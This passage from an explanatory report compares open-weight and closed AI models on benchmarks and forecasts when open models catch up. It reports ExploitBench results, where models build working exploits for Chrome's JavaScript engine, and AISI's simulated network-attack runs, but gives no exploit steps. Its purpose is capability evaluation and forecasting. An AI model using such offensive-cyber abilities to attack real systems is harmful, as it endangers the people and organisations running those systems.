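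The match is less complete on individual tests. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, reproduces Moonshot AI's own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. R&D World collected the scores for the two closed models from developers' documents.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0% | 64.7% | 52.2% |
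| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 51.1% | 56.8% | 41.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.2% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| BrowseComp | 92.1% | 86.9% | 84.4% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all four tests. It beat Mythos Preview on two and was practically level with it on GPQA Diamond, but trailed it by almost six points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The two other open-weight models in Moonshot AI's table, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 43.0% and 42.6% on that test. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, scored lower overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so it is unlikely to have passed Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam. If no other open-weight model had passed it either, the lag on that test was at least 7.9 months on 3 December and still growing.

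The comparison is imperfect because different companies ran the tests with different software. The independent Epoch Capabilities Index would be better evidence, but its 1 September scores predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. In those scores, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably passed GPT-5.4 Pro, but it is uncertain whether it would match GPT-5.5 on the index.

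In cybersecurity, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview as early as August. Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 4.6 points, so the results are consistent with equal ability. Counting from 7 April, GLM-5.3's lag on this test was 4.2 months to its announcement, or at most 4.8 months to the release of its weights if they came out in August.

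Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that other models can now build exploits as well as Mythos Preview can. Anthropic favours restricted access for such models, which gives it a reason to stress the danger of an open-weight rival, but it has no obvious commercial reason to rate that rival as equal to its own model. Epoch AI's cyber index also supports that rating, if Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from mid-October.

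ExploitBench covers only the step from a known flaw to a working exploit. On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. In AISI's first tests in April, Mythos Preview completed it in three and GPT-5.5 in two, according to R&D World. Ten runs are too few to rank the three models on these results. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six. An open-weight model could therefore match the April version of Mythos Preview and still trail the later one.

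The gap to GPT-6 Astra also depends on the test. In Moonshot AI's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than two months after Astra's first release. On HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, Astra led 65.8% to 39.4%, and that gap had been open for about three months in early December. The Terminal-Bench result is weaker evidence because a separate study found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen some of that benchmark's hidden rules in training.

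Kimi K3.1 Pro compares less well with closed models in actual use than on benchmarks. IT之家 reports that it ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how well users' tasks turn out, based on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. The ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ranking does not give a lag in months, but it suggests that a model can match closed models on an index and still trail them in daily work.

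### Forecasts of catching up

The company Doubleword extended a shrinking lag to zero and predicted that an open-source model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so the forecast was wrong on this index. Doubleword's alternative forecast, a steady lag of five months, was also too long by this measure, since Raschka counted a lag of about three months.

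Meta's Llama 4, which many people had expected to narrow the gap in 2025, was much further behind on the ECI at release than DeepSeek-R1 had been earlier that year. In late 2024, Epoch AI correctly expected the lag, then about a year, to shrink rapidly. By May 2026 it was six months or less on the ECI.

Anthropic expected in April that the abilities of Mythos Preview would eventually spread to many other models, but Fasano and colleagues give no date for that forecast. Applying AISI's range of four to seven months to Mythos Preview, despite AISI's warning, would have predicted a match between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3 appeared within that period, on 14 August, and matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But Mythos Preview still led after 7 November on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a non-cyber test, so the prediction would have been wrong there.

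The 7.6-month median calculated above also gives dates to check against later scores. If the pattern of 2025 and 2026 continues, an open-weight model has an even chance of matching GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI by about 10 December 2026, and Claude Fable 5 by late January 2027. Nobody can check scaling01's opposite forecasts for Chinese models, from the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, until late 2027.
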